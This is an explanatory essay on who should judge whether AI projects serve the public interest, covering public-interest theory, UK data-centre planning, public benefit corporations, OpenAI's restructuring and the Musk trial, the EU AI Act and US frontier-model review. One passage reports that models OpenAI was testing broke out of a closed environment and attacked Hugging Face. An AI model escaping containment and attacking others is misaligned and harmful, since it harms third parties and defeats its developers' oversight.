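# Who decides whether an AI project serves the public interest

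## What it means to say that an AI project serves the public interest

A public-interest justification is an argument that a project should be permitted, funded or accepted because it benefits the public. Developers and governments make this argument for many kinds of AI project. An AI project here means building, training, deploying or housing a particular AI system. Examples include a model that selects welfare claims for fraud checks, a general-purpose model, and a data centre that houses such models. Those who claim a public benefit seldom have to prove it to anyone. Who should judge such claims is a question for AI governance, but the idea of a public interest is far older than AI, and political theorists and lawyers have long argued about what it is and whether it exists.

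The UK government estimates that the country will need around 6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030, about three times what it has now, and says that this matters for realising the benefits of AI. One large project is a £10 billion campus at Blyth in Northumberland, with room for up to ten data centres. *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), puts the number of full-time jobs on the site at 400, with more during construction. That is £25 million of investment per job. Data centres aren't built chiefly for the jobs on site, so this figure doesn't count against the campus, but it does mean that the public case rests mostly on wider benefits, which are hard to measure. British statistics have no industrial category for data centres. The briefing's estimate that they add £4.7 billion a year to the economy comes from the industry's trade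 body, techUK, which averaged a range of international studies.

A local council in England can only partly test the claim that such a campus benefits the public. It must give "substantial weight" to the national need for data centres when it decides a planning application, so it can weigh that need against local harms but can hardly question whether the need is real. A developer can also ask to bypass the council and use the national planning route. Ministers told the UK Parliament that a data centre may enter this route if the Secretary of State thinks it is of national significance and it meets the other legal requirements. The Secretary of State then weighs the project's overall benefits and harms, but is part of the government whose estimate of need is in question.

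The criteria for these decisions are still in draft. Anyone may comment on the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026) until 8 January 2027, and a cross-party committee of MPs began examining it on 4 December 2026, according to the UK Parliament's *National Policy Statement for Data Centres Committee launches call for evidence* (2026). The committee can recommend changes to the policy but does not rule on individual campuses.

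### Four accounts of the public interest

People mean different things by "the public interest". In *Where it all starts*, Bitonti distinguishes five conceptions of it, and the public administration scholar Barry Bozeman identifies three broad approaches. Four ideas cover most of these meanings.

Some theorists hold that the public interest is a standard independent of what people want. The journalist Walter Lippmann took it to be whatever people would choose if they saw the facts clearly, reasoned well and set their own advantage aside. In a recent version from legal philosophy, Boot (2024) argues in *The Public Interest* that something is in the public interest if it increases people's opportunities to pursue the permissible ends they all share as equal members of the public. Such accounts let a critic argue that a popular project does not serve the public interest. Their weakness is that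 equally rational people still disagree about which means will work and how to rank the ends, as Galston (2007) points out about Lippmann in *An old debate renewed*. Two such people could disagree about Blyth because one cares more about cheap electricity and the other about a domestic AI industry.

A simpler idea is that the public interest is what the majority wants. This fits how democracies already make decisions, but a majority can overlook harm to a few people. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) gives the example of harassment. Everyone has an interest in being free from it, but a threat that only a marginalised group faces may never get the majority's attention.

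Utilitarians would instead add up everyone's gains and losses, counting each person equally. Galston recounts that the newer school of welfare economics denied that anyone can compare one person's gain with another's loss, which makes the sum impossible. Economists fell back on the test that a policy should make someone better off and nobody worse off, but almost no public decision passes it. Some then asked only that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. A policy can pass that test even if it raises a household's bills and nobody compensates the household. The philosopher Virginia Held made the deeper objection that the no-losers test assumes the starting point is fair. If the present distribution is very unjust, it may be in the public interest for some people to lose.

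A looser version of the same idea treats the public interest as whatever balance results when interest groups compete, without trying to calculate it. That balance depends a good deal on who has influence with the minister. Foxglove's *Data centres National Policy Statement and environmental impact* (2026), a letter from civil society organisations to the technology secretary, notes that industry had engaged with the government on national planning status for data centres before the draft policy went out for comment, and quotes techUK's announcement that the government had accepted its call. This may be perfectly proper lobbying, but it is a poor measure of what the public stands to gain.

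The remaining view is that the public interest is whatever a fair process produces. Nobody then needs to know the right answer in advance, which is useful when the facts are as uncertain as they are with AI. Galston objects that there are many possible procedures, such as majority voting, deliberation among citizens and rule-bound bureaucracy, and that each already reflects a view about what matters. The disagreement about what the public interest is therefore becomes a disagreement about which procedure to use.

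### The charge that the term is empty

Given this much disagreement, some political scientists concluded in the early 1960s that the term had no content. Galston cites Glendon Schubert, who denied that there was any public-interest theory "worthy of the name"; Frank Sorauf, who complained of "semantic chaos"; and Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom, who thought the phrase often meant no more than the speaker's own view of a desirable policy. On this reading, calling an AI project "in the public interest" means only that the speaker likes it.

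Cohen and Suzor observe that government AI policies and the mission statements of leading AI companies both contain commitments to the public interest, but that this shared language hides the lack of any agreement on what the commitments require. The law does not settle the question either. Boot points out that European data protection law allows some otherwise forbidden uses of personal data for reasons of "substantial public interest", but neither clearly defines the public interest nor provides a procedure for determining it.

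The political philosopher Richard Flathman replied to the sceptics in 1966 that governments would still have to justify policies to people who disagree, even if everyone stopped using the phrase "public interest". They would only have to "wrestle with the problems under a different heading". He seems right that the question is unavoidable, but that doesn't show it has an answer.

*The Public Interest and Individual Interests* (Held, 1970) argues that an interest is more than a want, because to assert an interest is to claim that one can justify it. These claims conflict, and Held considers several formulas for settling the conflict, such as the preponderance of individual interests, the interests that everyone has in common, or a single moral standard, but finds none of them satisfactory. Someone therefore has to judge case by case, weighing the justifications that each side gives. Held argues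 that a judgement between rival claims is valid only if there is some method for reaching it, so anyone who uses the term "public interest" meaningfully presupposes a political system, "however primitive or complex", that can decide.

If a company says that its model serves the public interest but recognises no method by which a rival claim could defeat its own, then on Held's view nobody can yet call its claim valid. Held's argument does not identify the best method. The method's result could also be wrong, because Held thought that no policy could be in the public interest if it conflicted with the minimal values that define a society.

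Bozeman defines the public interest as the outcomes that best serve "the long-run survival and well-being of a social collective", where the collective counts as a public. He adds that what is in the public interest can change within a single case as conditions change. A data centre justified by a 2026 forecast of demand may no longer be justified by a 2029 one.

Feintuck looked at how British and American courts and regulators had used the term "public interest" over several centuries. In seventeenth-century England the public interest protected private property against the Crown and Parliament, while in the twentieth century the US Federal Communications Commission invoked it against dominant economic interests. Feintuck argues that the term should centre on equality of citizenship and act as a counterweight to whichever groups hold most power. He also resists reducing it to procedure,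 because a procedure can run correctly and still leave some people as second-class citizens. People also dispute what equality requires, but Feintuck's version excludes some things that a bare appeal to "benefit" would allow, such as a system that benefits everyone except the people it watches.

### Five requirements for public interest AI

Theresa Züger, who leads a research group on public interest AI in Berlin, and Hadi Asghari drew on Held, Bozeman and Feintuck to set out what an AI system would need in order to serve the public interest. They have five requirements:

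- Public justification. Whoever proposes the system explains to fellow citizens how it will improve a given problem, why it is the best solution among the alternatives, and what it is for other than profit.
- Equality. The system serves equality and human rights, or at the very least does not undermine them.
- Deliberation and co-design. The people whom the system affects, and not only its users, have a say in its design.
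- Technical safeguards. These cover accuracy and data quality, privacy, and safety and security.
- Openness to validation. Outsiders can inspect the system and its results, and can reach someone with the power to change it or shut it down.

HIIG's *When does an AI serve the public interest?* (2022), which presents the work of Züger's group, adds sustainability as a sixth condition.

Züger and Asghari apply the requirements to two cases. The Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs used the first, a system called SyRI, between 2014 and 2019 to look for welfare and tax fraud by combining many sources of data on people in mainly poor neighbourhoods. They find that it fell short on every requirement. By their account, it did not succeed in detecting fraud, and the government kept its workings secret, arguing that fraudsters would otherwise game it. UNICEF's Project Connect does much better. It uses computer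 vision to find schools in satellite images, so that governments and others can see which schools lack internet access, and it had added the locations of 23,100 schools in eight countries when they wrote. Its team publishes its methods and data, and other ways of mapping so much land would have taken more resources. However, Züger and Asghari could not easily tell whether the citizens concerned had any meaningful say even in this project.

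The most disputable part of the scheme is its treatment of profit. Züger and Asghari hold that projects that primarily serve profit fall outside the public interest, even when they have good effects. This would exclude the Blyth campus and most large commercial models before anyone had looked at what they do. Their reasons are that markets fail in well-known ways and that a profit motive tends to work against real participation. But health systems routinely buy medicines from profit-making firms and judge the medicines by what they do for patients. It seems better to treat profit as a reason to be suspicious of the evidence than as a disqualification.

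### What a justification must contain

A testable justification for an AI project has to start with a problem and name who would benefit. The claim that "Britain will be 4 gigawatts short of the capacity it needs by 2030" could turn out to be false, whereas nobody can show that "AI will benefit the country" has failed. A project in Blyth could benefit local residents, the British firms that might rent computing power there or the operator's shareholders, and a gain for one group is not automatically a gain for the others.

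To judge whether an AI project serves the public interest, we need to compare it with an alternative. For a fraud-detection model, the alternative could be current practice or more human inspectors. For a data centre, it could be computing power from abroad or a factory using the same grid connection. This comparison is easy to leave out, and without it almost any project with some good effect looks justified.

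The justification needs evidence that someone other than the project's promoter can check. techUK's £4.7 billion figure is some evidence, but it is an average of international figures, and techUK has a stake in the answer. Finally, the justification must identify who the project would disadvantage. Clark and colleagues report that data centres use around 2.5% of the UK's electricity and that the sector's consumption may rise fourfold by 2030. Grid connections are scarce, so a data centre that gets one sooner may leave someone else waiting longer.

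The British government has gone some way towards such a list. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) asks developers for benefits under five headings: lower electricity bills, investment in local communities, high environmental standards, jobs and apprenticeships, and national security. The covenant is voluntary, and "strategic" projects that meet its tests get help towards a faster grid connection. The headings cover who benefits and some of the costs, but not what else the country could do with the same electricity.

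### Safe, lawful and worth having

People arguing about AI projects often confuse whether a project is safe, whether it is lawful, and whether it is worth having. A project is safe if it is unlikely to do serious harm, which engineers and evaluators can test, though imperfectly. Courts decide whether it is lawful. Whether it is worth having depends on whether its benefits justify its costs compared with the alternative, so a project can be safe and lawful but still not worth having.

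An AI project can have a worthwhile aim and still be unlawful. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ordered a stop to SyRI because it violated the right to private and family life under the European Convention on Human Rights. Neither the organisations that sued, nor the government, nor the judges disputed that catching fraud serves the public. Conversely, a council could replace its telephone line with a chatbot that breaks no law and endangers nobody but answers residents' questions slightly worse than the staff did. The chatbot would pass a safety test and judicial review, in which a court checks whether a public decision was lawful, not whether it was right.

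In medicine, different bodies answer these questions. A regulator decides whether a drug is safe and effective enough to sell, and a separate body carries out a health technology assessment to advise whether a health system should pay for it. No one has a settled claim to decide which AI projects are worth having, but there are five main candidates. Developers could decide, because they know their systems best. Governments could decide, because they answer to voters for the result. An independent body could weigh the evidence and publish its advice, as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) does for treatments in England. A citizens' jury, a small group of residents chosen by lottery to resemble the population, could hear the evidence, deliberate and give a reasoned verdict. Or the decision could rest with any body that follows a fair procedure, which includes giving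 its reasons in public and hearing appeals.

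## The case for leaving the decision to developers

Most AI projects go ahead because their developers think they are worth having, much as a novel comes out because a publisher thinks it is worth printing. Nobody designed this arrangement, but there is a good case for it.

Developers know their systems better than anyone else. They chose the training data, they have seen the test results, and they often know about faults before release. An outside committee would have to get most of this information from them. Developers also learn from how people use their systems. In a 2026 statement of its plans, OpenAI describes a phase of several years in which it released its systems and learned in this way.

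Users' choices are evidence too. If millions of people use a model, and some pay for it, it probably does something they value. This evidence doesn't depend on the company's opinion of itself. OpenAI wants to give everyone a personal AGI (artificial general intelligence, loosely an AI that can match people at most intellectual work) to use "in whatever way they choose". One person might use it to contest a parking fine and another to learn Portuguese. They don't need to agree on what the public interest is, because nobody has to rank the two uses.

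The argument from innovation is that many firms experimenting independently will find benefits that no committee would foresee. A general-purpose model has no fixed uses when a company builds it, so a committee deciding in advance would have to guess at them. If a hundred firms each try something, most will fail at their investors' expense and a few will find a new use. A committee makes one decision for everybody, and it would have a reason to be too cautious, since people would blame it for a harmful project that it approved but would never hear of a good one that it refused.

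On this view, whoever wants to stop a project should bear the burden of proof. Developers can seldom prove a new project's benefits in advance, so requiring such proof would stop many good projects along with the bad ones.

These arguments work best for products that people are free to refuse. Claimants in poor Dutch neighbourhoods did not choose SyRI, the government's fraud-detection system, and people who live beside a data centre do not agree to its presence by using a chatbot. The argument from independent bets also depends on failed bets mainly hurting the people who made them.

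Events in July 2026 weakened the argument that developers should decide because they know their models best. Models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, reports that OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that they did not need to stop it. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack, and by then Hugging Face had made the attack public. OpenAI surely still knew more about these models than any regulator did, but not enough to protect a third party.

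### How companies bind themselves

Besides asking for trust because of their knowledge, the largest developers have written the public interest into their founding documents. OpenAI's mission is to "ensure artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Anthropic's certificate of incorporation commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". Willison (2026) published this wording from documents that a researcher had obtained from the state of Delaware. The 2021 version instead committed the company to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity".

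Both companies are now public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines these as for-profit companies that name at least one specific public benefit in their certificate of incorporation. Their directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the named benefit, but the law does not specify how much weight to give each.

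The law gives directors broad protection when they strike this balance. It upholds their decision if they were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. Owning the company's stock does not in itself count as a conflict. Directors also owe no duty to the people the named benefit is meant to help.

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance. The plaintiffs must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, if the shares trade on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million where that is less. For a company worth $500 billion, the threshold is $10 billion if it is unlisted and $2 million if it is listed. A stock market listing may therefore increase the pressure for profit while also letting far more people go to court over the public benefit. This will soon matter, because Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for a public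 sale of its shares, is dated 26 October, and OpenAI is reportedly planning a sale for 2027 or sooner. A stockholder who met the threshold would still face the lenient test for directors' decisions, and would probably lose.

Public benefit corporation status does more to protect directors who want to put the public first than to compel those who don't. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the company was worth that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong person to run it. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern against the price.

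Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, thinks that the model is promising but that stockholders hold most of the power because they elect the board. In *Confronting AI's Ethical Mirror Test*, Strine (2025) suggests letting employees choose some of the directors. He also doubts that good intentions can survive competition without binding law, since stockholders will press a company with scruples to keep up with rivals that have none. He points to the tobacco, leaded petrol and opioid industries, which did not regulate themselves.

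Anthropic has added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with a say in who sits on its board. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders will largely run the company through a special share, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. The trust would take over only once enough founders had left. For now, how much this arrangement protects the public depends mostly on the founders.

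### OpenAI's change of structure

OpenAI is the best test so far of whether a company can commit itself to serving the public interest. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit because they worried about any one person or for-profit company controlling advanced AI. In 2016 it described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", according to a review of its filings by Fortune (2026). By 2017 the founders had decided they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. Musk wanted control, the others refused, and he left the board in 2018. OpenAI created the for-profit arm in 2019, and Microsoft had invested $13 billion by 2023, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

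In 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, opened a review that October. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, and Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit as "all of humanity". Jennings was therefore negotiating on behalf of all of humanity, although only Delaware's voters elect her. Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, who supervises charitable assets there, ran a review alongside hers. OpenAI gave up its first plan and proposed a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit's control.

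The two attorneys general agreed in October 2025 not to object. The main conditions in Jennings's announcement and in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) were:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the directors of the new corporation, and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders.
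- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that is within the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair may not sit on the corporation's board.
- Within a year, at least one more director must serve on the nonprofit's board alone.
- The corporation must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or of mission, and must pay for any experts whom the attorney general hires to review the change.

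These conditions go well beyond what Delaware law requires of a public benefit corporation. They are also much stricter about safety than about benefit. Directors must ignore profit when deciding whether a model is dangerous, but when deciding whether a safe product is worth having, they balance the mission against the stockholders' interests and the public receives an annual report.

Critics argued that the nonprofit received too small a share of the corporation and doubted that its control was real. It received 26%, with a right to more shares if the company's value rises far enough. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* cites an argument by Mowshowitz that a fair exchange would have left it with more than half. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman, of the campaign group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there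 was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified in 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay to a model, and that its requests for more data had held up others. Nobody has published the reasons for these delays, so it is hard to know how much the committee was asking the company to give up. Not For Private Gain found no sign that the committee, whose members are part-time, has its own staff. It is also not public whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face. By September 2026, weeks before the deadline, OpenAI had not named the second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, so Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the board he was supposed to check. Even so, Not For Private Gain had judged the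 final deal a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, and that seems right.

### The Musk trial

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and another founder, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust by abandoning OpenAI's mission and profiting from it. He asked the court to dismantle the for-profit business and remove both men, and OpenAI and Microsoft risked having to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* reports that Brockman acknowledged in court that he had agreed with the original promise to benefit humanity without needing financial returns, and that his stake might now be worth more than $20 billion.

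OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had supported a for-profit arm and that his donations had no conditions, so there was no trust to enforce. Musk by then owned a rival company, xAI, and they called the suit an attempt to damage a competitor.

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury of nine took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue after learning of the actions he complained about, and the jury thought he had known for longer. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, including a claim against Microsoft. Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder (2026).

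The court never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promise to the public. The case got as far as it did because a very rich donor with his own interest in the outcome was willing to pay for it. The people OpenAI promised to benefit had made no such donations, and they depend on an attorney general to act for them.

### Asking the public

Some companies have also asked the public directly. In 2023 Anthropic recruited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for the "constitution", the written principles that guide how its model Claude behaves. Around the same time, Meta piloted citizens' assemblies, and OpenAI funded research into democratic ways of governing AI.

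People who took part in 2023 could vote on a draft rule, but the more recent exercises ask for views and questions instead. In 2025 OpenAI convened a commission to gather views on how its philanthropy could address long-term problems, and published the commission's report. Anthropic has invited people to send in their hardest questions about AI, and has promised to show its work as it addresses them. Those who send in a question may get a good answer, but they do not decide anything.

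Cohen and Suzor object that in all such exercises the company chooses the questions, the participants and the timetable, and then decides which recommendations are feasible. They cite interviews with people who work in AI, which suggest that commercial labs mostly hold quick consultations on narrow points and seldom involve the public in deciding what problem to solve. Anthropic's participants could influence how Claude should answer, but they were not asked whether to build a more capable Claude. They were also all American, although people use the model in many countries.

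A developer could reply that somebody has to choose the questions, and that a company knows which of its decisions are still open. It could add that a company that committed to carrying out whatever 1,000 people voted for would be giving them responsibility without liability for the result. These are reasonable points about how a company should run its own product. But a developer who makes them concedes that the exercise is a form of market research, so it can't use the exercise as evidence that the public has approved the project. A citizens' jury that someone else convenes would at least avoid this problem.

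### Promises that cannot fail

The management scholar Christopher Marquis argues in *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* (2025) that a mission such as benefiting all of humanity is so vague that it can justify almost any course of action. His example is xAI, which adopted the mission to "understand the universe" and built a polluting supercomputer near a predominantly Black neighbourhood in Memphis. It is hard to say what evidence would show that xAI had failed in this mission, and the neighbours cannot cite the mission to object to the pollution.

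Marquis's further claim that Delaware law demands no measurable standards is not quite accurate. At least every two years, a public benefit corporation must give its stockholders a statement of the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, and facts about how well it has done. But the board picks the standards, nobody outside has to check the result, and the company need not publish the statement. A company could meet all its own targets without benefiting anyone much. Experts told ABC News that Anthropic's filing likewise leaves it wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. OpenAI's agreement with California requires it to publish its annual report, but not to use anyone else's measure.

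Developers can answer that a mission has to be broad when nobody knows what the technology will be used for, and that a narrow target would soon distort the work. A company's conduct can also be tested even if its mission can't. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, suggests that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic faced such a test when it wanted to restrict the US military's use of its models, including for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Axios, the Pentagon blacklisted the company, and rivals accepted the terms it had refused.

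The refusal is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up business for a principle. It also supports Strine's worry about competition, since the Pentagon could get what it wanted from other companies. But it doesn't show whether refusing was in the public interest. Someone who thinks elected governments should decide how their armed forces use AI could see it as a private company overriding a public decision.

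### Risk without consent

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) uses a thought experiment to argue against leaving the decision to developers. A taxi driver reaches a bridge that is starting to lift and offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. A sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Altman deciding whether to release a new model that he thinks carries some risk of human extinction. The model might do far more good than saving five minutes, but the possible loss is also vastly greater, and nobody knows its probability. Unlike the driver, Altman does not ask the people he would put at risk.

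The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% risk of human extinction in return for advanced AI, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter", because AI might help humanity survive other threats. Häggström points out that such a limit can't apply separately to each release. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving them all would fall below one half at the 35th. He puts the current risk well into double digits, and argues that developers should have to show that it is small before release.

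Häggström concedes that AI projects can't be required to get informed consent from everyone they affect, as doctors must from patients before they operate. If every person could veto any project that affected them, no large project would go ahead, and the technological progress that has made people richer would have stopped long ago. If some people had no veto, they would bear the risk without having consented. Developers' best reply to a demand for consent is that nobody asked each citizen's permission for railways or electricity either, and that refusing to build AI also harms people who never agreed to it, such as patients who might have had a new treatment.

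The reply defeats an individual veto, but it doesn't show that the developer should decide. Häggström himself concludes that a society can consent collectively, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. He thinks no country has held such an election. Readers who dispute his estimate of the danger and put the risk of extinction near zero can discount much of his argument. It would still apply, with less force, to the disruption of jobs and daily life that AI companies themselves predict, because even people who don't use chatbots have to live in an economy that chatbots have changed.

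The burden of proof should probably depend on the project. It makes sense to ask critics of a new photo-editing app to show that it does harm, because users can delete it. But if a project could do severe and irreversible harm to people who never chose it, the developer should have to justify it to somebody who doesn't profit from the decision.

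## The case for leaving the decision to governments

If someone who doesn't profit from a project should judge it, the government is the obvious candidate. Voters elect governments and can replace them, but nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic chose those companies' founders. People who aren't a project's customers can often influence it only as citizens.

Governments can also compare projects across sectors. A company that wants a grid connection for its data centre has no reason to think about the factory that would otherwise get it, but a government is responsible for both. If the government approves the data centre, it can tax the gains and spend the money on people who lost out. This goes further than economists' compensation test, which a project passes if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do.

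Finally, governments can bind companies by law. A developer that refuses a lucrative but harmful contract may lose it to a rival, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon, but a law applies to the rival too. Governments can also compel developers to hand over information, and they know things developers don't, for example about foreign hackers.

Governments have mostly used these powers to check whether AI is safe and lawful, and have seldom tested whether a particular project is worth having. The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale have proposed a system that would come closer to doing that.

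### A licence before sale

In most cases a company may sell an AI system unless someone shows that it breaks the law. Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, would reverse this. A high-risk system, such as one for policing, hiring or awarding public benefits, would be unlawful until its provider had justified it. The procedure would have five steps:

1. The provider audits the system against a set of principles, most of which come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. They include fairness, accuracy and using personal data only for the purpose for which someone collected it.
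2. The provider writes a justification. This is more than an explanation of how the system works, because it has to name a standard and prove that the system meets it.
3. A public authority evaluates the justification and grants or refuses a licence. The licence can allow some uses of a system and forbid others.
4. The justification, or a summary of it, becomes public, so that people can use it to contest a decision, complain to a regulator or sue.
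5. Regulators keep watching the system after its release, through audits or licence renewals.

Suppose an employer uses AI to rank job applicants. Today, a rejected applicant who suspects bias has to learn that the system exists, find out how it treats other people, and persuade a regulator or a court. The applicant will probably lose if the evidence is unclear. Under a licensing system, the provider would have to show before the first sale that the ranking was fair, and would not get a license if the evidence was unclear.

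Malgieri and Pasquale see an early form of this idea in the GDPR, which already makes organisations responsible for demonstrating that they handle data lawfully. They read that duty as a presumption that automated decisions are illegal until the organisation justifies them. But the GDPR doesn't generally require permission in advance, so organisations seldom have to prove they comply until someone investigates.

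Malgieri and Pasquale argue that regulators should act before an AI system is released, partly because large companies can treat fines as a cost of doing business. A late ban can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT and the companion chatbot Replika, which distressed some users who had come to depend on them. Malgieri and Pasquale think the bans were right, but that acting before release would have avoided the dilemma.

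Their best example of a partial licence comes from medicine. Researchers found that people who searched Bing for information about Parkinson's disease tended to have a slight tremor in their mouse movements, which only machine learning could detect. A licensing authority could let doctors use this finding for early diagnosis but forbid its use for discrimination. It might also license facial recognition for finding terrorists but not for catching speeding drivers or people who cheat on their benefits. In each case the authority would judge whether a use is valuable enough to permit, as well as whether it is safe.

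Most of Malgieri and Pasquale's criteria for a licence concern harm. The provider must show that its system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. "Appropriate" could cover whether the system is worth using, but they don't require the provider to compare it with current practice. A council chatbot that answered questions slightly worse than the staff it replaced might therefore get a licence.

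The proposal's practical difficulty is finding an authority that could do the licensing. Malgieri and Pasquale would start with the largest companies' most troubling practices, perhaps with systems that affect more than a million people, and would charge fees to fund the regulator. Critics of the EU's draft AI law had doubted whether the technical standards bodies it relied on could judge civil rights questions. Malgieri and Pasquale agree that such bodies would need money and new powers, and reply that existing institutions may have to adapt until someone proposes better ones. That isn't very reassuring, since they also think developers often have vastly more resources than the authorities that monitor them. They don't estimate what licensing would cost or how many useful systems it would delay.

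### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act is the law closest to this proposal. It bans a few uses of AI outright, places strict duties on high-risk systems and lighter ones on systems such as chatbots, and leaves the rest largely alone. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider will have to show through a conformity assessment that it meets requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. For most of the high-risk uses on the Act's list, the provider can do this assessment itself.

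Malgieri and Pasquale called the draft a "timid" version of their own idea. They objected that the assessment covered only high-risk systems, that its requirements hardly mentioned fairness, and that the documents stayed confidential, so the people affected could not use them.

A provider can meet all of these requirements without showing that its system benefits anyone. Fourie (2025), in *Deciding How to Respond*, argues that the Act "lacks a mechanism for assessing societal benefits alongside risks" and traces this gap to the European Commission's preparatory work. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment listed six problems for the law to solve. Only one was the risk of failing to make the most of AI, and there the Commission was mainly concerned with Europe's ability to compete with other economies.

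Fourie's criticism is right about individual projects but slightly too strong about the Act as a whole. When the Commission considers adding a kind of system to the high-risk list, it must consider the size and likelihood of the benefits to individuals and society. This affects how strictly the law treats a whole category, but no official has to make the same assessment for a particular system.

When a welfare agency buys a fraud-detection model, only the agency judges whether the model is worth having. This weakens the argument that a safety law shouldn't assess benefit because people won't buy what they don't want.

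Fourie wants to add a discussion of benefits to the existing assessment of risks. Policymakers would agree on rules for the discussion, debate with others what a system would enable people to do, and then make a decision for which they are accountable. This would improve how governments decide while leaving the decision with them.

### Article 59 and who judges it

The Act contains one explicit public-interest test for individual projects. Data protection law normally restricts the reuse of personal data for a new purpose, but Article 59 makes an exception inside a regulatory sandbox, where developers build and test systems under an authority's supervision. There, a developer may use personal data lawfully collected for another purpose to develop, train and test an AI system, if the system is meant to safeguard a "substantial public interest".

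The system must serve one of five areas: public safety and health, the environment, sustainable energy, the safety of transport and critical infrastructure, or the efficiency and quality of public administration. The developer must also need the data to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and anonymous or synthetic data must be insufficient for that purpose. The developer must keep the data in an isolated environment and delete it afterwards, and the work must not lead to decisions about the people the data describes.

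The national authority that runs the sandbox makes the first judgement on whether a project meets the test, when it decides which projects to admit. Data protection authorities help supervise how the developer uses the data, and people can complain to them or go to court. Article 59 does not give a citizens' panel or an independent assessor of benefits any role in the decision.

These are serious safeguards for privacy, but they do little to test whether a project will benefit the public. The five areas are so broad that almost any software a ministry might commission could count as improving the efficiency of public administration. The authority doesn't have to compare the project with an alternative. It must publish a short summary of the project, its objectives and its expected results, unless the project involves sensitive operational data from the police or from border, immigration or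 asylum authorities. The public therefore learns what the developer hopes to achieve, but may learn nothing about the projects that people would most want to check. The developer can also be a public body, in which case one part of the state judges whether another part is serving the public.

### The American review of new models

The United States has come closer than the EU to deciding when companies may release their most powerful models, although officially the decision remains with the companies. Under President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the National Security Agency uses a classified test of a model's hacking abilities to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model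 to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with the government. Under the order, these provisions cannot be read as requiring a licence.

Ten days later the government took a much stronger step when the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports that, by Anthropic's account, the order cited "national security authorities". In a notice reposted by Willison (2026), Anthropic announced on 30 June that the department had lifted the controls and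 that it would start restoring access the next day.

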